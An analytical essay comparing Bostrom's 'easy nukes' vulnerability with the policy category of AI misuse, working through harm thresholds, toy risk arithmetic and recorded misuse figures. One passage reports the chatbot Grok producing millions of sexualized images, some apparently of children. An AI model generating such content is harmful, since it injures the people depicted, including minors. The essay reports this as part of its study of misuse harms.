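# The size of harm in easy-destruction risk and in AI misuse

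## The two classifications and what each one sorts by

Easy-destruction risk and AI misuse are two categories researchers use for deliberate harm done with technology. Easy-destruction risk is the danger that some invention will let a few malicious people devastate civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "Type-1 vulnerability", one of four types, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). AI misuse, which policy documents also call malicious use, occurs when a person or group uses an AI system to cause harm. It ranges from faking a voice on the telephone to getting help with a biological weapon.

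The categories overlap, because a terrorist with a capable enough AI system could belong in both. But they come from different lines of work, and a risk counts as easy-destruction risk only if it threatens damage on the scale of a civilization, while AI misuse includes harm of any size.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and no one can put it back once it is drawn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, and he attributes this to luck, since no one has been choosing with any special care.

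To show what a black ball could look like, he imagines a different history of the atomic bomb, in which a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass are enough to make one. In the actual history, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to make, which is a large part of why so few states have the weapon.

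Szilard would first think of secrecy, but he cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and that would spread the secret. A government that believed him could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method on their own. The government could instead confiscate glass and batteries, but it would miss plenty of both. Eventually nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious destroy many cities. In the hopeful version, people live on under constant surveillance, without electricity or glass. In the other, society breaks up into nuclear civil wars, which may stop only when nobody can build a bomb any more. The people in this story are no worse than those who lived through the real 1930s and 1940s. The only difference is the physics, and no one knew in advance how that would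 turn out.

Bostrom generalizes from this case to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, as long as the world stays in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three parts. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone abhors. No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people have a wide range of motives, so a few would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them.

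He calls these few the apocalyptic residual and thinks it plausible that they number more than one person in a million, which would be more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. Their motives could be unrelated, and he lists ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

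He then sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types, each with a nickname from his own example:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors have incentives to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
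- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after a feared accident in particle physics): some technology carries a hidden risk, so that people with ordinary good intentions devastate civilization by using it.

In all four types, devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. The types differ in who does the damage and why, not in how much harm they require. In a Type-1 world, too many people are able to cause devastation. Hardly anyone wants to blow up a city, but if enough people can, some will. In the Type-2 cases, ordinary motives such as money, convenience or fear of an enemy are enough to lead people to cause devastation.

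Bostrom's remedy for Type-1 is therefore policing thorough enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction, and his remedy for Type-2a is global governance strong enough to bind states. Both would be drastic changes, and he does not say whether they would be worth their dangers, which include totalitarian surveillance. The typology is meant to help people think about that kind of trade-off, not to classify crimes.

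### Misuse, accident and structure

The misuse category comes from AI policy, where people applied it to more immediate dangers. By the time Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act out of malice. The examples at the time were deepfakes (realistic synthetic video, images or audio) for political disruption or automated phishing, and drones that could serve as flying improvised bombs. An accident means that an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something.

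Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that this pair left a lot out, because both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They added a third perspective, which they called structural. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, its interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization. Nobody misused the trains, and they did not malfunction. AI could have a similar effect if it let one state track another's missiles and submarines, because a state that fears losing its deterrent has a reason to escalate early in a crisis.

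They also suggested telling the perspectives apart by asking whose behavior would have to change for the risk to fall much. In a misuse case, it is a malicious person, whose motives, incentives or access could be changed. In an accident, it is an engineer, who could have been more patient, competent or cautious. In a structural case, changing any one person's behavior would barely reduce the risk.

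This scheme looks nearly the same as the four vulnerabilities. Misuse resembles Type-1, accident resembles Type-0, and structural risk resembles the two kinds of Type-2. The worry about AI and submarines is close to the "safe first strike" scenario. The resemblance extends to cases that are hard to classify. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to later investigations, which found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that jumpy braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Incentives were therefore to a considerable extent responsible for what looked like an accident.

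Bostrom classifies a much bigger accident the same way. He imagines that the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 per cent chance that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. Its leaders might have tested anyway, fearing that Hitler would not wait. Nobody would have wanted the resulting catastrophe, but Bostrom counts the case as Type-2a because competition would have driven the decision to test.

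Misuse is not simply the AI subset of Type-1, because Bostrom's scheme also takes the size of the harm into account. The two hard cases have the same causal structure, but the Uber crash killed one pedestrian, while the other case ends all life on Earth. A classification based only on causes would group them together, whereas Bostrom's excludes the Uber crash because it did too little harm.

The current standard version of the policy scheme is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, among them nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations. It too has three categories, and it calls them malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The definition of misuse is a little tighter than the earlier one, since it covers actors who deliberately use AI systems to cause harm, where "unethical"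 use could be merely careless or selfish. Under malicious use the report lists four groups:

- AI-generated content and criminal activity, which includes scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery of people who never consented to it
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons

The list starts with harm to one person at a time and ends with weapons that could kill a great many people at once, but it sets no threshold for serious harm. The report covers "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues state that a risk's inclusion does not imply that it is likely or severe. They also warn that their three categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, the manipulation section is under malicious use, but part of it concerns companion apps that developers optimized for engagement and that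 users became psychologically dependent on. That dependence could have happened without anyone intending it.

### How the MIT repository divides the same ground

A third scheme is useful here because it is built from other people's published classifications of AI risk, not from a new theory. Slattery, Saeri and a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) extracted each risk from those classifications and coded it. The latest count, in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), is 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. If size of harm were a common way of sorting AI risks, we would expect it to appear somewhere in that collection.

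The team uses two taxonomies side by side, both of which it publishes in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. One is causal and has three variables:

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Entity | human, AI, other |
| Intent | intentional, unintentional, other |
| Timing | before deployment, after deployment, other |

A risk counts as "intentional" if it comes about as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the label can apply to an AI system as well as to a person, and it does not require malice. The classic misuse case (a human, acting intentionally, after deployment) is the most common combination in the database. It accounts for 18 per cent of all risks in the 2024 edition of *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, who have since added documents up to March 2025.

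The other taxonomy sorts by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domain for malicious actors has three subdomains. The first covers disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Another covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, including cases as minor as students handing in AI-written essays as their own. The remaining one covers cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. Its short description on the MIT AI Risk Initiative page ranges from cheaper malware to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The longer account by Slattery and colleagues adds attacks on power grids and choosing the best place to release a biological agent.

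Neither taxonomy has a variable for severity. The closest thing is "mass harm", which appears in one subdomain alongside harms that can be quite small. It also appears in a different domain, under AI systems with dangerous capabilities, where the cause may be a malicious person, a misaligned system or a simple failure. Someone looking for the civilization-scale risks in the database would have to read the entries, because the filters can't isolate them.

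In the March 2025 data, Slattery and colleagues assign 5 per cent of all risks to fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 5 per cent to cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. These figures reflect how often each kind of risk comes up in the literature, so a row about plagiarism and a row about engineered pandemics each add one to the total. This is a good way to map what people have written about, but it doesn't measure how much harm to expect. The team does not present the equal percentages as a finding that the two categories are equally important.

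### A condition of the world and an act

The categories differ most in what they describe. A Type-1 vulnerability is a condition of the world, and it can exist before anyone has been hurt. In the story about Szilard, the dangerous period starts with the discovery, well before the first city burns, and ends only when some protection arrives or people lose the ability to make the bomb. Misuse is an act, which requires a person, an AI system and a purpose. Police forces and companies can therefore count incidents of misuse, but a Type-1 vulnerability is not an event that can be counted this way.

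Both classifications take intent into account. The misuse classification sorts cases by what the user was trying to do. For Type-1, Bostrom assumes only that some proportion of a large population will want to do terrible things. He then sorts by how easy the technology is to use and how much destruction would result in total.

The two classifications also differ in which technologies they cover. Misuse in this sense involves only AI. The vulnerable world hypothesis covers technology in the widest sense, including institutional designs and ideologies, and has no separate type for AI. A reckless race to build superintelligence is an example of Type-2a, and AI-monitored cameras are part of a possible remedy for Type-1.

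Since the categories sort by different things, a harm can fall in one of them, in both or in neither. If a scammer clones a woman's voice and phones her father to say that she needs money at once, that is AI misuse, but it comes nowhere near devastating civilization. Bengio and colleagues cite documented cases of this kind, including some against company executives who authorized transfers of millions.

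The reverse case is a world in which anyone can build a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. Bostrom says this would definitely qualify as a civilizational vulnerability. A person could build such a bomb without using an AI system, and so without misusing AI.

A harm can belong to both categories. In another of his examples, five semi-skilled people work for a year and produce a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release. If they succeeded because an AI model supplied the expertise they lacked, their use of the model would be misuse, and a world in which such groups can succeed has a Type-1 vulnerability. This case is hypothetical, but Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

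If a self-driving car misjudges a junction and hits another vehicle, the harm falls into neither category, because it is small and nobody intended it.

These four cases are easy to classify because each is at an extreme, but automated cyberattacks fall in between. A criminal group may deliberately use AI to break into thousands of organizations and do real but limited damage to each. Does that harm belong with easy destruction, with misuse, or in another category, such as Type-2b?

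The other question is how large "the risk from malicious use" is, and the answer depends on how small an event people count. A forecaster who counts telephone scams may put the chance of harmful AI misuse next year at 99 per cent, and one who counts only pandemics may put it at 1 per cent, yet the two may agree on how likely each event is.

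## How the threshold for easy destruction works

Forecasters can compare their numbers if they first agree on how much harm counts. For easy-destruction risk, Bostrom sets the threshold at civilizational devastation. By this he means a "destructive event" that kills 15 per cent of humanity, cuts world output by more than half for over a decade, or is in some other way "at least as bad as" either of these. A Type-1 vulnerability makes such devastation "extremely likely".

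Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which relies on United Nations projections, puts the world's population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, so 15 per cent is about 1.245 billion people. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) has a slightly lower estimate of 8.2 billion, 15 per cent of which is 1.23 billion. World output is now well over $100 trillion a year at market exchange rates, so the economic benchmark means losing more than $50 trillion a year for more than ten years.

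Nothing in the twentieth century came close to either figure. Bostrom notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. Estimates put the drop in world output during the Great Depression at 15 per cent at most, and the economy made up most of the loss in a few years, although some models show lasting damage to trade.

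### Why the bar is below extinction

Bostrom also describes a stricter version of his hypothesis, in which the harm has to be an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its future. He sets the main threshold lower because he wants the hypothesis to help decide whether to leave the semi-anarchic default condition. Leaving it would take far more surveillance or far stronger global governance, and people have reasonable objections to both. The harm has to be bad enough to outweigh those objections, but it doesn't have to kill everyone. For example, someone who deeply distrusts state surveillance would presumably still accept more of it if nothing else could prevent "occasional region-wide destruction", and someone who values national sovereignty might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

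This explains why the threshold is below extinction, but not why it is at 15 per cent and 50 per cent. Bostrom stipulates those numbers, and his own examples would support lower ones. Suppose an attack killed everyone in the United States. That would be about 343 million people by the Census Bureau's estimate, or 4 per cent of the world's population. The country produces about a quarter of world output, so the direct economic loss would also fall below the threshold. Unless the aftermath did much more damage than the attack, this would not be civilizational devastation, yet most people would surely accept drastic measures to prevent it. Bostrom expects that in his "easy nukes" story, once a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

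So the threshold is probably higher than its purpose requires. This makes the hypothesis harder to satisfy, which is reasonable when the proposed remedy is so drastic. But a technology can then fall short of a Type-1 vulnerability and still be dangerous enough to justify much of what Bostrom proposes.

Where the threshold is set also affects which dangers look largest. Bostrom thinks technology plausibly poses a greater risk than nature, but he is less sure of this for devastation than for existential catastrophe. Presumably this is because a natural disaster that kills a sixth of humanity is much easier to imagine than one that kills everyone.

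### Many attacks or one

The threshold applies to the total harm, not to each attack. In the "easy nukes" story, no single bomber can devastate civilization, because making hundreds of bombs and getting them into hundreds of cities without being caught would be very hard even if one bomb were easy to make. But hundreds of different people might each destroy one city, and Bostrom points out that they would not need to coordinate. A plot that requires hundreds of conspirators is likely to fail because someone will talk or lose heart, but unconnected attackers don't have that problem.

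He therefore has a rule with two branches. A Type-1 vulnerability exists if a moderate amount of harm takes hardly any effort, or if an extreme amount takes only a moderate effort. The more destructive one attack is, the harder it can be to carry out before the technology stops qualifying. He compares three cases:

- In "very easy nukes", anyone at all can make the kitchen-sink hydrogen bomb. This definitely qualifies.
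- In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. This "might not quite" qualify, because most cities would probably escape. The danger from a well-funded terrorist organization would still rise substantially, and Bostrom names Al-Qaeda in 2001 and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, in 1995.
- In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same amount of work produces a pathogen that can kill billions. This qualifies, since only one group has to succeed. Bostrom adds that both organizations tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

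The second and third cases are equally difficult for the attackers. They differ only in how many people each successful attack kills, which is enough to move the technology across the threshold.

### The arithmetic

A simple formula captures the trade-off:

**expected deaths a year = people able to attack × share who try each year × chance of success × deaths per success**

Bostrom doesn't put numbers on the three cases, so all the inputs here are invented. For very easy nukes, if a billion people can make the bomb, one in a million of them tries each year, and half of those succeed, there are 500 successful attacks a year. For the two harder cases, if three teams try each year and each has a one in ten chance, there are 0.3 successes a year on average.

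| Case | Successes a year | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | 500 | 500,000 | 250 million |
| Moderately easy nukes | 0.3 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | 0.3 | 2 billion | 600 million |

In the first case, deaths pass 1.245 billion after 2,490 successful attacks, or about five years. With so many attacks, luck would typically move that date by only a few weeks. The second case would take about 83,000 years to reach the same total, and would take 83 years even if the technology became a thousand times more dangerous.

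Bio-doom works differently, because no actual year would have the average death toll. Either no group succeeds and nobody dies, or one succeeds and two billion people die. The important figure is therefore the chance of at least one success. If successes come independently at a steady average rate of 0.3 a year, we should expect 1.5 of them in five years. The chance of none in that time is e^−1.5, or 22 per cent, so the chance of devastation is 78 per cent.

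The formula's result also depends heavily on whether "one in a million" is a yearly rate or a fixed number of people. Bostrom says only that more than one person in a million plausibly belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the thousand would-be bombers in the first case are the only ones there will ever be, and each tries once, the attacks stop after 500 successes and 250 million deaths. That is 3 per cent of humanity, which is below the death benchmark. Deaths pass the benchmark only if new people keep joining the residual. This is an extra assumption, though a plausible one, since people's circumstances change and Bostrom expects the first attack to give many other people the idea.

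His remark that hundreds of bombers would be enough needs a similar check. Five hundred attacks reach 1.245 billion deaths only if each one kills about 2.5 million people. A hydrogen bomb in a very large city might kill that many. Smaller bombs would not, so with them his claim depends on the economic benchmark or on what follows the explosions, such as fallout, famine and the abandonment of cities. The formula leaves all of this out, as well as how people would protect themselves. They would flee the cities, as they do in Bostrom's story, so each later bomb would kill fewer of them.

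Bostrom uses the same trade-off to argue that reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization would not help much. He supposes that a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. The actual figure may then be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Reaching the death benchmark would take 1,245 successful attackers at a million deaths each, 125 at ten million, 13 at a hundred million and two at a billion. Halving the number of people with that aim helps only where the number of attackers is already close to the number required, and he estimates that it would cut Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

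Bostrom doesn't show the calculation, but the figure is easy to reproduce. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number of attackers required could lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, with each equally likely, halving the residual changes the outcome in 5 to 10 per cent of cases. The result depends on that even spread, and Bostrom claims only that the spread is roughly plausible.

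### Published versions of the same model

The literature on extraterrestrial life contains an argument much like the bio-doom calculation. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations if they ought to be common. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) proposes that every species that reaches the space age soon learns to engineer its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual then designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

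John Sotos put this idea into mathematical form in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). In his basic model N people or groups act independently, and each has the same chance P of ending civilization in any given year. The chance that civilization survives for y years is then

**(1 − P)^(N × y)**

When P is small, the median survival time is about 0.69 divided by N × P. In another invented example, 10,000 people have the ability and each has a one in a million chance of using it successfully in a given year, so the median is 69 years. If a million people have the ability, it is about eight months. Sotos estimated the spread of the relevant skills from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and got a median of decades to centuries for human civilization, even with optimistic assumptions about human psychology. He also calculated that after 80 times the median,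 or 80 successive halvings, only one civilization in 10^24 would be left.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends the formula to groups with different yearly chances by multiplying together each group's chance of not ending civilization. When the chances are small, this is nearly the same as adding the groups' values of N × P. For example, if a thousand specialists each have a one in 100,000 chance per year and a million amateurs each have a one in 100 million chance, the two groups contribute equally, and the median time until civilization ends is about 35 years. Taking the technology away from every amateur would only double that time.

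These models show the role of numbers very clearly, but they are weak evidence about the real risk. The basic version keeps P and N fixed, so it leaves out responses such as developing a vaccine or tightening access to laboratories. It treats ending civilization as a single act, so it covers only the bio-doom branch of Bostrom's rule, and it sets a higher bar for destruction than he does. The most important input is the chance that a capable person would want to do such a thing and manage it, which no database records. That chance can't be inferred from the lack of evidence of alien civilizations either, since there are many other possible explanations for it. Carl Sagan made this objection in 1978, when he called it premature to conclude that civilizations destroy themselves. The physicist Michael Nielsen opens his essay on Bostrom, discussed below, with Sagan's remark.

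### Where the wording is loose

Bostrom's definition of devastation uses the singular "event", and 2,490 bombings over five years are not obviously one event. He must mean to add them together, because otherwise "easy nukes" would not qualify, and he says that in that scenario one would expect "a civilization-devastating amount of destruction". An event therefore seems to include all the harm that the apocalyptic residual does with one technology.

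There is still a gap when the harm comes from two technologies. If malicious people kill 8 per cent of humanity with one weapon and 8 per cent with another, the total is above the threshold for devastation, but neither weapon reaches it alone. The definition of Type-1 refers to "some technology", while the vulnerable world hypothesis refers to "a set of capabilities", so a world could apparently fit the hypothesis without containing a Type-1 vulnerability.

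The phrase "at least as bad as" includes harms other than deaths and lost output. An event that left most of humanity permanently disabled would surely count. In less clear cases, people will disagree about how bad one kind of harm is compared with another. Even the two official benchmarks are not obviously equal. Dividing a loss of $500 trillion over a decade by 1.245 billion deaths gives about $400,000 per death. Regulators in rich countries usually value preventing a death at much more than that. By their standards, the economic benchmark is easier to meet, although an economic collapse on that scale would also kill a great many people.

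The economic benchmark also needs a baseline. Bostrom's comparison with the Great Depression suggests measuring the fall from the level output had already reached. If we measured it from the expected trend instead, a world that would have grown by 3 per cent a year could meet the benchmark by not growing at all for 24 years. Nobody would call that devastation, so the baseline should be the level already reached.

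A bigger problem is that Bostrom sets no period over which to add up deaths, though he requires the fall in GDP to last more than a decade. If attacks killed 40 million people a year, the total after 31 years would be over 1.2 billion, which is 15 per cent of today's population. But Statistics Times reports a projection of ten billion people by 2058, so even with those deaths the world would probably have more people than it has now. The period would be horrifying, but civilization might well survive it.

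Bostrom says that vulnerabilities open and close, so one could add up the harm for as long as a vulnerability stays open. This works for short periods. But if the vulnerability never closes, any steady rate of deaths eventually reaches the threshold, including the 15,000 a year from moderately easy nukes. The definition needs a time limit, and Bostrom's remark that bio-doom would probably destroy civilization "within a few years" suggests that he has a short one in mind.

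The choice of period also affects the meaning of "extremely likely", for which he gives no number. In his informal statement of the hypothesis, he writes "almost certainly" instead. He says that bio-doom reaches the threshold, but writes only that civilization would "probably" be destroyed. With the invented rate of 0.3 successes a year, the chance of devastation is 78 per cent after five years, 95 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after about fifteen. Someone who takes "extremely likely" to mean 95 per cent would say that this world has a Type-1 vulnerability over ten years but not over five.

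If there is one success per century on average, the chance of at least one is 5 per cent over five years and 63 per cent over a hundred. We could accurately call such a world fairly safe or more likely than not to be ruined, depending on the period. It would therefore be clearer to replace the adverb with a probability over a stated period, such as the chance of losing 15 per cent of humanity within ten years.

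The definition is still useful, because any sensible reading of it includes very easy nukes and, with the numbers used here, excludes moderately easy ones. The wording matters for technologies in between.

### Is there any trend towards the threshold?

The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether the world is moving towards the danger Bostrom describes. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he noted that many people in technology think small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these.

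Hanson quotes two others in support. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, claimed in 2012 that a lone person could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. An index he looked at of weapons' theoretical killing power rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon had about the same killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons required large support teams.

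Deaths per successful attack rose enormously in the twentieth century, but the number of people able to attack with the worst weapons stayed tiny. This is a good reason to doubt that the world has been moving gradually towards a Type-1 vulnerability.

Bostrom's hypothesis requires only one discovery, not a trend, so the record of past weapons is a weaker reason to doubt that an easy means of mass destruction could appear. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes how Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. A chart of every explosive up to 1944 would have given him no reason to change his mind, because those explosives were chemical and the bomb used nuclear fission.

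Nielsen also argues that an easy method of mass destruction could exist even though no one has stumbled on it yet. People usually find dangerous weapons by using a better understanding to decide where to look, and a directed search can quickly find what a billion years of random events missed. Nor is energy what makes nuclear weapons expensive. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000. The obstacle is the fissile material, and the next technology may not have a similar one.

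Bostrom adds that there could be only hours or days to respond. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The danger would then appear in data only after the first attacks.

These replies show that the lack of a trend doesn't rule out a Type-1 vulnerability, but they give no positive evidence that one is likely, and Hanson's demand for data remains fair. Hanson and the two other writers he relies on all wrote before the current AI models, and before some developers took precautions against helping novices with biological weapons. These developments are a reason to look again at how many people are able to attack, although the precautions don't measure that number.

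Hanson also worries about choosing such an extreme threshold. He fears that very unlikely disasters may be a bad guide to policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. We can imagine extreme scenarios that call for more governance and others that call for less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. Bostrom partly concedes this. He says he is giving one consideration in favor of stronger policing and global governance, not an overall verdict, and he warns that a surveillance system built for emergencies could become "turnkey totalitarianism". But if 1.2 billion deaths is the standard for harms from too little control, the comparison should also include the worst harms from too much control, and Bostrom deliberately says little about those.

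### A line or a scale

Nielsen is uneasy about treating whether the world is vulnerable as a yes-or-no question. He contrasts the vulnerable world with a "Friendly World", in which we are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make it near-inevitable that civilization "will be extinguished". He says there is a continuum of positions between the two, and that his wording is only one possibility.

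Bostrom and Nielsen could agree about everything that is going to happen and still give the world opposite labels, because their thresholds differ. Suppose that some future technology is bound to lead to the deaths of a quarter of humanity, and that no technology will ever threaten the rest. Bostrom would call that world vulnerable, but under Nielsen's formulation it is friendly, because civilization is not extinguished.

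Nielsen also doubts the hypothesis is testable in the usual sense, because it concerns every technology anyone might develop. Even if someone invented a cheap device that killed us all, this would not prove the outcome had been near-inevitable. He thinks what we learn can still raise or lower the hypothesis's plausibility, and that fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics should make us cautious.

He adds that a technology's destructiveness depends on its surroundings. Fire does less harm in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings, and a pathogen's death toll depends on people's immunity. Better defenses could therefore reduce a technology's "deaths per success" enough to bring it below the threshold, even if it became no harder to use.

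Nielsen disagrees most strongly with Bostrom about the remedy. He finds it "not at all clear" that the benefits of Bostrom's surveillance would outweigh its drawbacks. That doubt affects the threshold, because Bostrom set it by asking how much harm would justify such measures. Bostrom calculates that constant monitoring of everyone on Earth, at about $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The main objection is the loss of liberty, not the expense, and anyone who gives liberty more weight than Bostrom does should want a higher threshold. Nielsen wonders whether people could design a surveillance system that suppresses catastrophic risks and protects freedom at least as well as we do today, though he doesn't claim to know how. If someone built one, the objections to surveillance would be much weaker, and a danger far smaller than 1.2 billion deaths could justify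 it.

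## How much harm AI misuse has done, from harassment to cyberattacks

The recorded harm from AI misuse is far smaller than 1.2 billion deaths. It ranges from a single faked photograph to the theft of millions of personal records. The total is hard to estimate, partly because many victims never report the harm. When they do, it may still be unclear whether AI caused it or only helped with a crime that would have happened anyway.

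### Harassment and sexual deepfakes

The typical incident has one victim, usually a woman or girl. Someone uploads a photograph of a classmate or former partner to a "nudify" app, gets back a fake nude, and shares it or threatens to. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2 per cent said that someone had made sexual images of them without their consent. In the UK, 15 per cent of adults report having seen pornographic deepfakes.

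The largest known episode of AI misuse probably involved Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days around New Year 2026, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Nobody knows how many real people the images depicted.

There is no reliable yearly total. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and Bengio and colleagues note that embarrassment and fear of further harm keep many victims silent. Official counts could therefore be missing many cases. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 763 AI-related complaints of harassment or stalking made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. If the survey's 2.2 per cent held for the roughly 265 million adults in the United States, nearly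 six million of them would have been victims at some time. This comparison is rough, because the survey covers more than one year and may overstate the problem. But even a hundredth of the six million would be many times the number of complaints.

Money is a poor measure of this harm, because most of it involves no payment. In sextortion, someone threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more images. People under 20 made 11,316 sextortion submissions to the FBI in 2025 and reported losing $1.3 million in total, or about $115 each. The average AI-related investment scam cost its victim $145,000, more than 1,200 times as much. Few people would consider one such scam as bad as the extortion of 1,200 young people, particularly since the FBI notes that crimes against people under 18 sometimes lead to the victim's death.

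AI is responsible for most of the harm from sexual deepfakes. Faking such pictures used to take time and some skill with photo editing, and now it takes neither. AI's share of the harm from sextortion is much less clear, since many of the criminals hold real images that they tricked the victim into sending. Only 2 per cent of all extortion complaints to the FBI mention AI.

### Fraud

People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint center in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024. The average loss was about $20,700. For the first time, the FBI also published figures for complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 per cent of all reported losses.

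| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Average loss | Share of all losses from this crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,000 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $224,000 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19 million | $34,000 | 0.9% |
| Romance and other trust scams | 626 | $19 million | $30,000 | 2.0% |
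| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 | 2.4% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893 million | $40,000 | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or a supplier to get a company to send money. The averages and shares in the table are calculated from the FBI's totals.

The average loss in AI-related complaints is almost twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, is much more common among AI-related complaints, so the difference doesn't show that AI makes a scam twice as profitable. Within investment fraud, the average loss is $145,000 when the complaint mentions AI and $118,000 for all complaints.

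The true share of losses that AI caused could be well above 4.3 per cent or below it. Victims who never learn that their investment adviser was a chatbot will not mention AI in their complaints, and the FBI thinks this happens a lot. But a complaint counts as AI-related if it contains AI-related information, even if the scam would have worked without AI. The total is also too low because so much fraud goes unreported, as AARP (2026), an American organization for older people, points out.

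One of the largest documented deepfake frauds took place in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company. An employee joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues, and then transferred about $25 million. That is about 1,200 times the average loss in the FBI's data, but only about 0.1 per cent of the yearly total. Fraud losses come mainly from very many small and medium-sized cases. No single case is likely to change the total much, because a fraudster can't take more than the victim is able to transfer before somebody notices.

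Fraud also differs from most other harms here because it mostly moves wealth rather than destroying output. When a retired couple sends its savings to a criminal, the couple is poorer and the criminal is richer, but factories and farms produce as much as before. So $20.9 billion in fraud losses reduces world output by much less than $20.9 billion. Fraud still harms society through victims' distress, the effort spent committing and preventing it, and the loss of trust between people. It also harms people who never appear in the complaints. The FBI says that criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run many cryptocurrency investment scams with the forced labor of trafficked people.

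### What the worst cyberattacks cost before AI

Cyberattacks can destroy economic output as well as transfer money. The most expensive single attack, NotPetya, happened before attackers had useful AI. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. It entered Ukraine through an update to popular accounting software, copied itself from machine to machine, and within hours had disabled companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. A month earlier, another self-spreading program, WannaCry, had infected over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced hospitals in England to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

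It would take about 50,000 attacks the size of NotPetya to reach Bostrom's economic benchmark, or 14 a day for ten years.
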